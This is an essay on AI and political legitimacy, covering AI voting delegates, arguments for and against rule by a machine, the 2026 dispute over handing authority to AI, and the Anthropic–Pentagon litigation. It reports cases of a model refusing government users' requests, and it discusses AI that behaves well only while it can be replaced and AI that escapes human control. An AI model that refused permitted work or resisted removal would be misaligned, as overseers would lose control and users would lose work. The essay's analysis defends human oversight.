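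In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau made the classic objection to letting others decide for the people, which is that nobody can will something on another's behalf. He held that deputies may prepare laws, but a law the people have not approved in person is void, and he thought the English were free only while electing Parliament. He also argued that a people cannot promise to want whatever a certain man will want tomorrow, even if it wants what he wants today.

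Rousseau's standard would make every modern parliament illegitimate, which is a good reason to doubt it. But he accepted that others could carry out the people's laws for them, and this distinction between making laws and carrying them out is useful for AI agents. An agent that fills in a benefits form is carrying out its user's decision. If it votes on a housing law she has never thought about, it isn't expressing her will, because she hasn't formed one. Even if it correctly predicts what she would have thought, her consent is again only hypothetical.

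Defenders of AI delegates could reply that most voters already follow a party's advice, and that an agent which knows a voter's opinions might represent her better than a politician with tens of thousands of constituents. That could well be true on many issues. But she can hear the politician argue with opponents in public, and other voters can remove him if he does badly.

The essay itself describes several problems with AI delegates. Agents can drift away from their users' views, and in one experiment they were more likely to voice Marxist-style grievances after repetitive, grinding work. In another experiment, AI recommendations on how to vote on shareholder proposals matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could easily reverse them. This would be dangerous in an election or referendum. If two million voters relied on the same model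 and a carefully worded question misled it in 5% of cases, 100,000 votes would change. People make mistakes too, but they tend to make different ones, which partly cancel out.

AI companies also control the agents they supply. A user who asked her agent to file a complaint against the company that built it could not be sure that it would do its best. The essay calls for something like a trustee's duty of loyalty, technical means of detecting breaches, and trials where little is at stake. A law could impose the duty, but so far it is hard to see how an ordinary user would find out that her agent had argued her case badly. For now, it makes more sense to let agents gather information, draft letters and give advice while citizens cast their own votes.

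An AI agent could also accept an automated decision on its user's behalf. People already authorise lawyers to sign contracts for them, so the agent's click could count as the user's consent if the agent stayed within her instructions. She might tell it to choose a human caseworker whenever an agency offered one, which would make it easier for her to refuse automated decisions. But if she needs the rent by Friday and tells the agent to get the money as fast as it can, her consent is no freer than if she had clicked herself.

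## If a machine governed better than people, should it govern?

A claimant who needs rent money by Friday may not care who decides her claim, as long as the decision is quick and correct. Instrumentalists judge whole governments the same way, by results alone, so they would see a good case for replacing elected politicians with a machine that governed better. Proceduralists think it also matters who makes the decisions and how, even when the results are the same.

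### The case for yes

The strongest argument for rule by a machine has four premises:

1. Only its results can justify a government. They include how long people live, how many are poor and how fairly the government treats them.
2. A machine could get better results than elected politicians.
3. It could do so only if it had the final say, because voters and politicians would reject many of its best decisions.
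4. Worse government costs lives, and nobody is entitled to make other people pay that price so that he can keep his vote.

Suppose a machine could run a country's health service on the same budget with 3,000 fewer deaths a year. Anyone who wanted to keep the minister in charge would have to justify those deaths. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reports a similar argument from people in the AI industry. They say that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. By the same reasoning, if AI becomes demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters, refusing to give it control would be irrational or even unethical.

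Richard Arneson argues in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) that a system of government should be judged by its results. He points out that a vote is a share of power over other people, since voters help decide whether strangers go to prison or get medical treatment. He thinks nobody has a right to such power unless giving it to them makes the results more just. He doesn't reject democracy, but his view would allow a system with more just results to replace it.

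Jason Brennan goes further in *Against Democracy* (2016) and compares voters to a jury. A defendant could fairly object to jurors who ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens can object to ignorant voters for the same reason. He suggests experimenting with epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, for example by giving extra votes to people who pass a test. His argument could also apply to a knowledgeable machine.

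The weakest premise is that the machine needs the final say. If its plan for the health service is good, the minister can adopt it and save the same 3,000 people. The machine needs authority over her only for the good plans she would reject. She would probably reject some, since governments can ignore unpopular advice for years. But she would also stop some bad plans, and the argument assumes that those would be rare.

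*Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of the philosopher David Estlund, adds that experts may have worse options to choose from, so greater expertise does not always justify greater authority. Suppose that in a drought, a machine's rationing plan would save 100 million litres of water a day if everyone followed it, and an elected council's plan would save 80 million. If 60% of people obey the machine and 90% obey the council they voted for, the machine saves 60 million litres and the council saves 72 million.

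### Mill's good despot

John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), attacked the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were good. He could hardly imagine a good despot agreeing to do a job that required such extraordinary abilities. But he set this difficulty aside, because even a despot of "superhuman mental activity" would be managing the affairs of a "mentally passive people".

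Mill argued that few people think hard about a question when their conclusions will change nothing, and that people with nothing to do for their country stop caring about it. He thought such people also become easier to misrule, and that the mild despotism of Augustus had prepared the Romans for the harsher rule of Tiberius.

A despot might try to keep his subjects active by allowing a free press. Mill asked what such a despot would do when public opinion turned against him. If he always gave way, he would really be a constitutional king. If he did not, he would have to suppress his opponents or live in permanent conflict with them. A governing machine would face the same choice.

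Mill probably overestimated how active citizens are in a democracy. Most people vote every few years and do little else in politics, and some might put more energy into their towns and families if a machine ran the country. His evidence was mostly his own reading of history. He also thought despotism acceptable for peoples he considered uncivilised, and he worked for decades for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. His record is a good reason to distrust anyone who decides that others are not ready to govern themselves.

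Mill's argument is also about results, because he counts people's character among the things a government produces. An instrumentalist can therefore accept his argument and still choose the machine, if she thinks saving 3,000 lives a year justifies making the population somewhat more passive.

### What makes you boss?

Estlund's objection doesn't depend on results in this way. As the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians explains, he accepts that political questions have true answers and that some citizens are better at finding them, but he denies that this gives those citizens authority over everyone else. He calls the contrary view the "expert/boss fallacy".

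In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund replied to Bryan Caplan, an economist who wanted economists to have more influence. Estlund argued that reasonable citizens could doubt whether rule by economists or college graduates would benefit them. Those doubts did not have to be correct to count against such rule, because he thinks a justification for ruling people has to be one that every reasonable citizen could accept.

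Caplan answered in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people around too, for instance by imposing a tariff on consumers. If it is arrogant to boss people around because you know better, he asked, isn't it more arrogant to do so when you don't? In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agreed that majorities boss people but said that some bosses are legitimate. He had meant "What makes you boss?" as a real question, one that sometimes has a satisfactory answer. He later argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that there is such an answer for democracy, because it tends to decide better than chance and does so without ranking some citizens above others.

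A machine's long record of success could answer part of Estlund's question. If the machine had correctly predicted the effects of every major policy for twenty years, dismissing its forecasts would be unreasonable. But its record could not settle which effects were worth having. Reasonable people would still disagree, for example, about whether a country should accept slower growth to protect its villages.

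Brennan's reply to Estlund, which Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* calls clever, is that he only needs to show that incompetent people have no right to rule others, not that experts have a right to rule. This argument works well for the defendant with the bad jury, but less well for a machine. The defendant is entitled to a competent jury, and he can't object to competent jurors just because a machine would have judged slightly better. So by Brennan's own reasoning, a machine that governed better than people should govern only if human government were also so bad that nobody should have to put up with it.

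### When the ruler is not a person

Many objections to unelected rule are objections to being ruled by another person. Niko Kolodny's *Rule Over None* (2014) argues that democracy matters because it keeps people from being inferior to one another. If a king can command you and you don't have an equal say in his commands, you are his inferior, even if he is kind.

Kolodny argues that unelected rule is wrong because it places some people above others. If he is right, a machine that ruled everybody alike might be a better ruler than a good king, because it would not place any person above another. But somebody trained the machine, and somebody may be able to change its instructions. If a company's engineers could do that, they would be above everyone else.

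Thomas Christiano's argument in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) applies more directly to machines. He thinks a society must treat people as equals in a way they can see for themselves. Everyone is inclined to confuse the common good with their own interests, and people disagree about what their interests are. Giving each person an equal say is a visible way to treat them as equals despite this bias and disagreement.

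A machine might weigh everyone's interests equally, but it would need some view of what those interests were. Suppose it closed a village's church school because children learned more mathematics elsewhere. The parents might value the school for other reasons, and they could not tell whether the machine had weighed those reasons properly or ignored them. Christiano argues that people's own judgement should count, and nobody's would count here, even though these parents would be no worse off than parents elsewhere, who had no say either.

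Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being at another's mercy. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. A storm can ruin someone's life without dominating her, since only an agent can dominate. But Pettit's idea of an agent is broad. In *Group Agency* (2011), he and Christian List describe a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright as a simple agent. A machine that pursued goals for a whole country would surely be an agent too.

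The best reply to Pettit is that a master can change his mind, whereas engineers might build a machine that could never become cruel. Living under it would be more like living under a good constitution than under a master. If anyone could guarantee that the machine would never become cruel, Pettit's objection would be much weaker. But no engineer can yet guarantee this for an AI system that has to respond to events nobody foresaw, and a constitution works partly because people can interpret and amend it.

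Together, these arguments make it hard to see how a machine could rule legitimately. If a few people control it, they rule everyone else. If nobody controls it, nobody can protect people from it. If citizens control it on equal terms, they still govern themselves, with the machine as their tool.

### The threat of algocracy

John Danaher calls rule by algorithms "algocracy". In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand how it works. Algorithms can make better decisions than people by finding patterns that people cannot follow. The better they become, the more tempting it is to rely on them, and the less people can understand or contribute.

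Danaher considers two solutions. People could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but they would give up the benefits. Or they could accommodate algorithms by finding ways to keep up with them, such as better tools for inspecting them or closer partnerships between people and machines. He doubts that either would work without sacrificing other things people value.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that Danaher oversimplifies, because opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads the government to violate its duties to the public. For example, a minister who hides her reasons for cutting a benefit fails in a duty to claimants and makes the cut harder for them to contest. But an algorithm does not seem to have such duties. The paper concludes that standards made for human rulers do not apply to algorithms with quite the same force, and that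 critics need new arguments that rule by algorithm is illegitimate.

This is right about the algorithm but leaves out the people around it. Whoever puts an opaque system in charge of benefits, or keeps it there, still owes claimants an explanation. The right to rule comes with duties to the people ruled, so a machine that ruled with no person responsible for it would have a weak claim to that right if it could not have those duties itself.

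### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, AI companies were publicly arguing about rule by machines, which philosophers had once discussed as a distant possibility. On 25 November, Mills reported in Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude, had come to agree that humanity will hand over authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). They thought that in many cases humanity should do so. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

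Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a February interview that people would want to hand decisions to AI when lives or safety depended on them. In a 2024 essay, he suggested one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people. But he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, a view instrumentalists would find hard to accept. A spokesperson said that he had often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

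Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He said Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a particular task. Axios stood by its reporting.

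Rival executives had been arguing for human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, also reported that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Both sides had commercial reasons to look trustworthy, and Anthropic had gone public the week before.

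Much of the vocabulary of this dispute comes from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. In an October lecture at Harvard, he described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He said he despised the consensus. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), a published version of the lecture, notes that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

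Ball's main evidence against inevitability was that today's AI has caused far less unemployment than believers in the consensus would have expected. But slower displacement doesn't show that displacement will stop. He admitted that he could be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human ones, liberal societies might have to abandon many of their basic principles.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where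 the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thought it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Amodei's answer was about his own opinion, so it doesn't contradict Axios's report about his employees.

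OpenAI and Anthropic have stated similar positions. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures*, a set of principles for its policy work, would protect individual autonomy even if that meant somewhat less security and economic growth, much as Anthropic's Amodei would put self-determination ahead of efficiency and security. Mowshowitz thinks that most AI companies know that handing control to AI is unwanted but have no better plan for a world with superintelligence. The only alternative he considers at least as good is not building superintelligence.

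### A car, an interest rate and a welfare budget

Amodei's examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. Driving is an easy case. The car makes life-and-death decisions on the way, but the passenger chooses the destination, the legislature sets the speed limit, and a regulator can order the cars off the road.

Even driving involves some policy once one program controls a million cars. The program has to balance passengers' time against risk to pedestrians, for example when it chooses how fast to pass a school. A human driver makes that choice for one car, but when software makes it for a whole country, a public authority should set the standard.

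Setting an interest rate looks like governing, because it affects everyone with a mortgage or a job. But most democracies already leave it to unelected experts at a central bank, whose goals come from the law. A formula can even do the basic work. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed that the rate should equal

2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap,

where the output gap is the percentage by which the economy is producing more or less than it normally could. If inflation is 4% and output is 2% below normal, the formula gives 2 + 4 + 1 − 1 = 6%. If the weight on output doubles to 1, it gives 2 + 4 + 1 − 2 = 5%.

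A machine might estimate inflation and output better than any economist. But choosing between interest rates of 5% and 6% also means deciding how much unemployment to risk to reduce inflation. A law that only tells the central bank to pursue stable prices and high employment does not settle that.

Anne Jeffrey, a philosopher who defends a limited form of rule by expert institutions, thinks such rule can be compatible with political inclusion if the institutions give citizens several options they can act on. A country can have only one official interest rate, so citizens cannot each pick their own. The machine could instead give the central bank's committee its forecasts for rates of 5%, 5.5% and 6%. The committee would choose a rate and explain its choice to the legislature, as it does now.

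Allocating a welfare budget is governing, even if an official describes it to a machine as a task. A country with an extra £100 million to spend could give £5,000 each to 20,000 disabled adults or £1,000 each to 100,000 poor children. A machine could estimate how each payment would change people's lives, but no estimate can establish which group has the stronger claim, so the legislature has to choose. Once it has chosen, working out each family's payment is a task.

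Amodei's distinction is sound, but the name of a job doesn't show whether it counts as governing. That depends on whether someone with the authority to decide what counts as doing the job well has already done so. In the economy he imagined in 2024, the AI systems would be governing if they themselves decided what to reward.

### Judging the machine and taking power back

Even a committed instrumentalist needs a way to tell whether the machine governs well. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) discusses the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI direct humanity's future if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the aims they intended. Teslo asks how people could ever establish that it was aligned, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

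Some results are easy to check. If the health service has 3,000 fewer deaths, people can count the death certificates. But the effects of a pension reform may take thirty years to appear, and nobody can observe what another government would have done in the meantime. If the machine also produced the official statistics, it would be judging its own performance. Voters have similar trouble judging politicians, but an opposition party has a strong motive to find the government's mistakes. A country governed by a machine would need independent statisticians and auditors with the same motive.

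Good results so far would also not guarantee good results later. A company might update the model, or a new kind of crisis might reveal a flaw that had not mattered before. And a machine might behave well only while people could still replace it.

People would therefore need to be able to take power back. The legislature would have to keep the legal authority to remove the machine, and the country would need officials who could take over its work immediately. Citizens might also lack the leverage to force its removal if the state no longer depended on their labour. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement on a further difficulty: even if an AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

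Instrumentalists have their own reason to insist that people keep the power to overrule and remove a machine. Suppose a machine that nobody could remove would save 3,000 lives a year, or 150,000 over fifty years. If it also had a 5% chance of going wrong and killing five million people, the expected loss would be 250,000 lives, more than it was likely to save. A machine that people could overrule might save only 2,500 lives a year, or 125,000 over fifty years, because ministers would reject some of its good plans. But people could remove it at the first signs of disaster.

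## Who should set the limits on a privately built AI model?

Ministers can overrule an AI model only if they control it, and governments usually buy their models from private companies. Before officials use a model, the company has already trained it to refuse some requests and forbidden others in its terms of use. If those limits are bad, citizens can't vote out the company's leaders as they could a minister.

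### Power without office

A private business can set rules for its customers without consulting the public, as a restaurant does when it bans telephones. Governments have to answer to citizens because they can force people to obey, and because few people can leave the country to escape a bad rule. A company's customers can usually go elsewhere, so it is not obvious that companies must answer to the public too.

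Seth Lazar argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that some private companies govern people, so good intentions are not enough to justify their power. He thinks it also matters whether they are entitled to that power and whether they use it through fair procedures. People now find work, sell goods, meet partners and argue about politics through search engines, marketplaces and social networks. Lazar calls this network of relationships the "Algorithmic City". The companies that run it shape who can reach whom and on what terms, which he calls intermediary power.

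Suppose an online marketplace changes how it ranks products, and a woman who sells candles there loses half her customers. She has broken no rule and has no right to a hearing, and if she leaves, she will lose the rest of her customers. Software can also enforce a rule more completely than a state can. A driver can break a speed limit and defend himself in court, but a user can't send a message that the platform blocks.

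Language models give their makers similar power. A woman whose housing benefit has been refused might ask a chatbot whether to appeal. If the company has instructed the chatbot to avoid legal advice, the chatbot may just suggest a lawyer she can't afford. When millions of people use the same chatbot, that one instruction could affect more appeals than most ministers' decisions do.

She could try another chatbot, and this is a good reply to Lazar when switching is easy, because the company's rules are then more like a restaurant's than a state's. But switching doesn't help people who never chose the product. A criminal can use a model to empty someone's bank account, and the police can use one to watch someone, even if that person has never used the model. A company therefore owes the public the most accountability for the limits that protect people who aren't its customers. The biggest dispute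 so far about an AI company's limits concerned two limits of this kind.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts that Pentagon security officials cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding to fire.

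In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on killing without supervision and on surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people unsupervised, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

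The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told companies that work with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. He formally designated the company in March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts.

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond before the designation, though she added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The statute in the case, section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the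 military had deployed it. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which an official complained, among other things, that Anthropic had been hostile in the press. On 4 March, just after the designation, the same official had told Amodei that "we are very close here" to a contract.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The vote was two to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found ample support for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic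 refused an essential contract term, not because it favoured more regulation of AI.

Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different statutes. Lin's ruling lifted the government-wide ban and the order that contractors end all business with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit's keeps Claude out of military systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words show that it had other threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed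 pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. After Lin's ruling, the Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was likely to fight that decision too.

The courts disagreed about why Hegseth acted, and each had some evidence. He made his threat before Amodei publicly refused and tied it to the contract terms, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But a buyer who only wanted different terms would have found another seller rather than try to stop airlines and banks that serve the military from using Claude in their own offices. It is also hard to see how the same company could be so essential that the government might force it to supply Claude and so dangerous that nobody should buy from it. The Pentagon probably dropped Anthropic because of the contract and punished it so severely out of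 anger at its public criticism.

In Lin's account, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two limits on the military's version of Claude and could not see how the military used it. The refusals that annoyed officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the ordinary commercial version. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, worried instead about the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

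The difference matters for accountability because an officer can break a contract in an emergency and justify it afterwards, while the company can sue or stop supplying new models. If the model itself refuses, the officer doesn't have that choice, which may be good or bad depending on whether the order is lawful. Katsas's worry is a strong objection to refusals that surprise the user but a weak one to a written promise, especially as the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

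### The Pentagon's case

Anthropic's opponents can appeal to democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, the president chooses the defence secretary with the Senate's consent, and Congress can question both about a war, but nobody elected Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The institute objects to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems and then keeps a "private veto" over lawful operations. It argues that such a supplier creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

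Rozenshtein (2026) makes the same point in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, arguing that if Lockheed Martin sold the military an F-35, nobody would want the company to decide which missions the plane could fly. He also asks readers who sympathise with Anthropic to imagine that a different president is in office in 2029 and xAI refuses to let its model support civil rights enforcement. In his view, that president should be able to stop using the model.

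The weak point in the Pentagon's case is the word "lawful", because many limits on surveillance used to be practical rather than legal. Suppose the law lets analysts read records that people have made public or that data brokers sell. If 1,000 analysts can each study 20 people a day, they would need more than 46 years to get through 340 million Americans, but a model could do it in days. Anthropic says mass surveillance of this kind is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. If so, officials who promise to obey the law are promising very little, and the voters who are supposed to hold them accountable may never learn about the surveillance.

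### The supplier's case

In a free society, a company can usually decide what to sell and on what terms. Anthropic did not try to stop the Pentagon from buying a different model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to one. He publicly accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic had also trained Claude and knew how it tended to fail, and a company should not have to sell a product for a use in which it believes the product will fail, such as brakes for racing cars.

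Refusal also has political value, because governments have always needed other people's cooperation to do terrible things, and some of those people have said no. Their ability to refuse would protect little if a government could ruin anyone who did. In its request for a rehearing, reported in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic is right about this. A company that refuses a contract's terms can fairly lose that contract, but making it lose unrelated customers as well punishes it for disagreeing with the government.

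One of Anthropic's limits would also have helped keep officials accountable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that leaving judgements about war and peace to AI takes responsibility away from military officials and ultimately the president. A commander who sent out an autonomous weapon would still be responsible for sending it. But if it killed the wrong family, he could say he had not chosen the target, and no other person would have chosen it.

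However, a supplier's refusal is an unreliable way to govern the military. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If they all had, the refusal would have worked, but a handful of executives would then have made national defence policy, and they might use the same power for worse causes. American constitutional law limits how far the government may delegate its powers to private bodies. A contract term delegates much less, but one set by the only available supplier could have nearly the same effect.

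### The case for Congress

Rozenshtein thinks the real problem is that a defence secretary and a chief executive were negotiating such rules at all. Neither could bind the next defence secretary or the next company. He wants Congress to specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, what companies must or must not build into them, and what the military must report about how it uses them. Congress already regulates weapons and military purchases in great detail. A statute would still apply after a change of supplier or president.

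He also thinks Anthropic's limits are more debatable than they look. Some analysis of public information might reveal threats, and some autonomous weapons might kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do. Reasonable people disagree about these limits, so he would leave them to Congress. A legislature could also make finer distinctions than a contract does, such as letting a ship's guns fire automatically at incoming missiles but requiring a person to approve any attack on a building.

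Rozenshtein has the best answer to who should decide, which is Congress, but he doesn't explain what should happen until it does. When he wrote in February, Congress had set some reporting requirements but no substantive rules on which uses of AI the military may pursue. A majority in Congress might also deliberately leave the president free of such rules. In the meantime, the ordinary rules of buying and selling are a tolerable substitute. Under those rules, Anthropic can refuse, the Pentagon can buy elsewhere, and neither can punish the other. If Congress does pass a law allowing mass surveillance, Anthropic should still be free to refuse to take part, just as a doctor can refuse to attend a lawful execution.

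### What the law requires of developers

American states have gone further than Congress in limiting civilian models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that train the most powerful models and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not retaliate against employees who warn of serious dangers.

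New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, according to *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026. California allows up to 15 days. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

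None of these laws sets out in detail what a model may do. Under California's law, a company writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. A company that promised to test every new model for help with biological weapons could be fined for skipping the test before a launch. It could change the promise, but only publicly. The main advantage of such a law is that legislators can enforce it even if they know less than the engineers. The main disadvantage is that a company can avoid fines by promising little.

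The fines are also small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the law covers. Publicity and lawsuits may worry a developer more. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The lawyers who brought it argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by pointing out that its system acted autonomously.

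State laws also affect people who can't vote for the legislators who write them. A developer will rarely write one safety framework for Californians and another for everyone else, so California's legislators in practice set rules for people in Texas and Kenya. This is better than having only executives set the rules, because some of the people affected can vote the legislators out. But the others' lack of representation is another reason to prefer a national law for companies that operate nationally, as long as it is no weaker than the state laws.

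### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Under its main terms, each company will set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to check whether they work, and have a committee of its board review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories added that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

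These commitments go further on audits than California's law and come sooner than Illinois's, but no one announced a way to enforce them. Trump called them "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quotes him as saying, "It's almost like a constitution". A constitution normally lets someone outside the government overrule it, but here the auditor reports to the board of the company that hired it, and the public has no right to know if the board ignores a warning. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the industry, but without legal powers the committee could ask companies questions and not compel them to act.

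The auditor and the board committee are a forum in Bovens's terms, but they share the company's interest in its success, and the company decides the consequences. Suppose an auditor tells the board that a model can break into hospital computers, and the board releases it anyway because a rival is about to launch. A state attorney general could sue under a statute, but the other signatories could only express disapproval under the accord.

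Voluntary restraint has some value. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though no law required it to. But Duball also cites a *New York Times* report that the company had ignored its own staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face hack. A company's caution can vary from month to month, so the public needs someone outside the company to notice when it lapses. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord's own supporters partly agree with him. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for example, called it "a start".

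### Asking the public directly

Members of the public, as well as legislators, could set a model's limits. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran an experiment to try this. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. Its staff had written the existing list. For the experiment, about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region, proposed principles and voted on one another's.

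The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, so each person judged only a few dozen statements. They used Polis, an online tool that sorts people into groups by how they vote. To find statements that every group supports, it multiplies the groups' levels of agreement. If 90% of a group of 800 people and 20% of a group of 200 agree with a statement, it has a 76% majority overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement that 70% of each group supports has a smaller majority, but it scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and ranks higher. A minority can therefore block a principle that it strongly dislikes.

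The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half and put more weight on objectivity and on accommodating people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, reported that the two models did equally well in language and mathematics tests, and that people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. On contentious subjects, it was more likely to reframe a question positively than to refuse it.

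These results show that ordinary people can write usable principles without making a model worse. But Anthropic chose the question, removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, reworded the rest and decided what to do with the trained model. It kept its own constitution for Claude rather than adopting the public's, though in 2024 it added a principle on disability rights from the experiment. Only Anthropic had the power to reject the other side's version.

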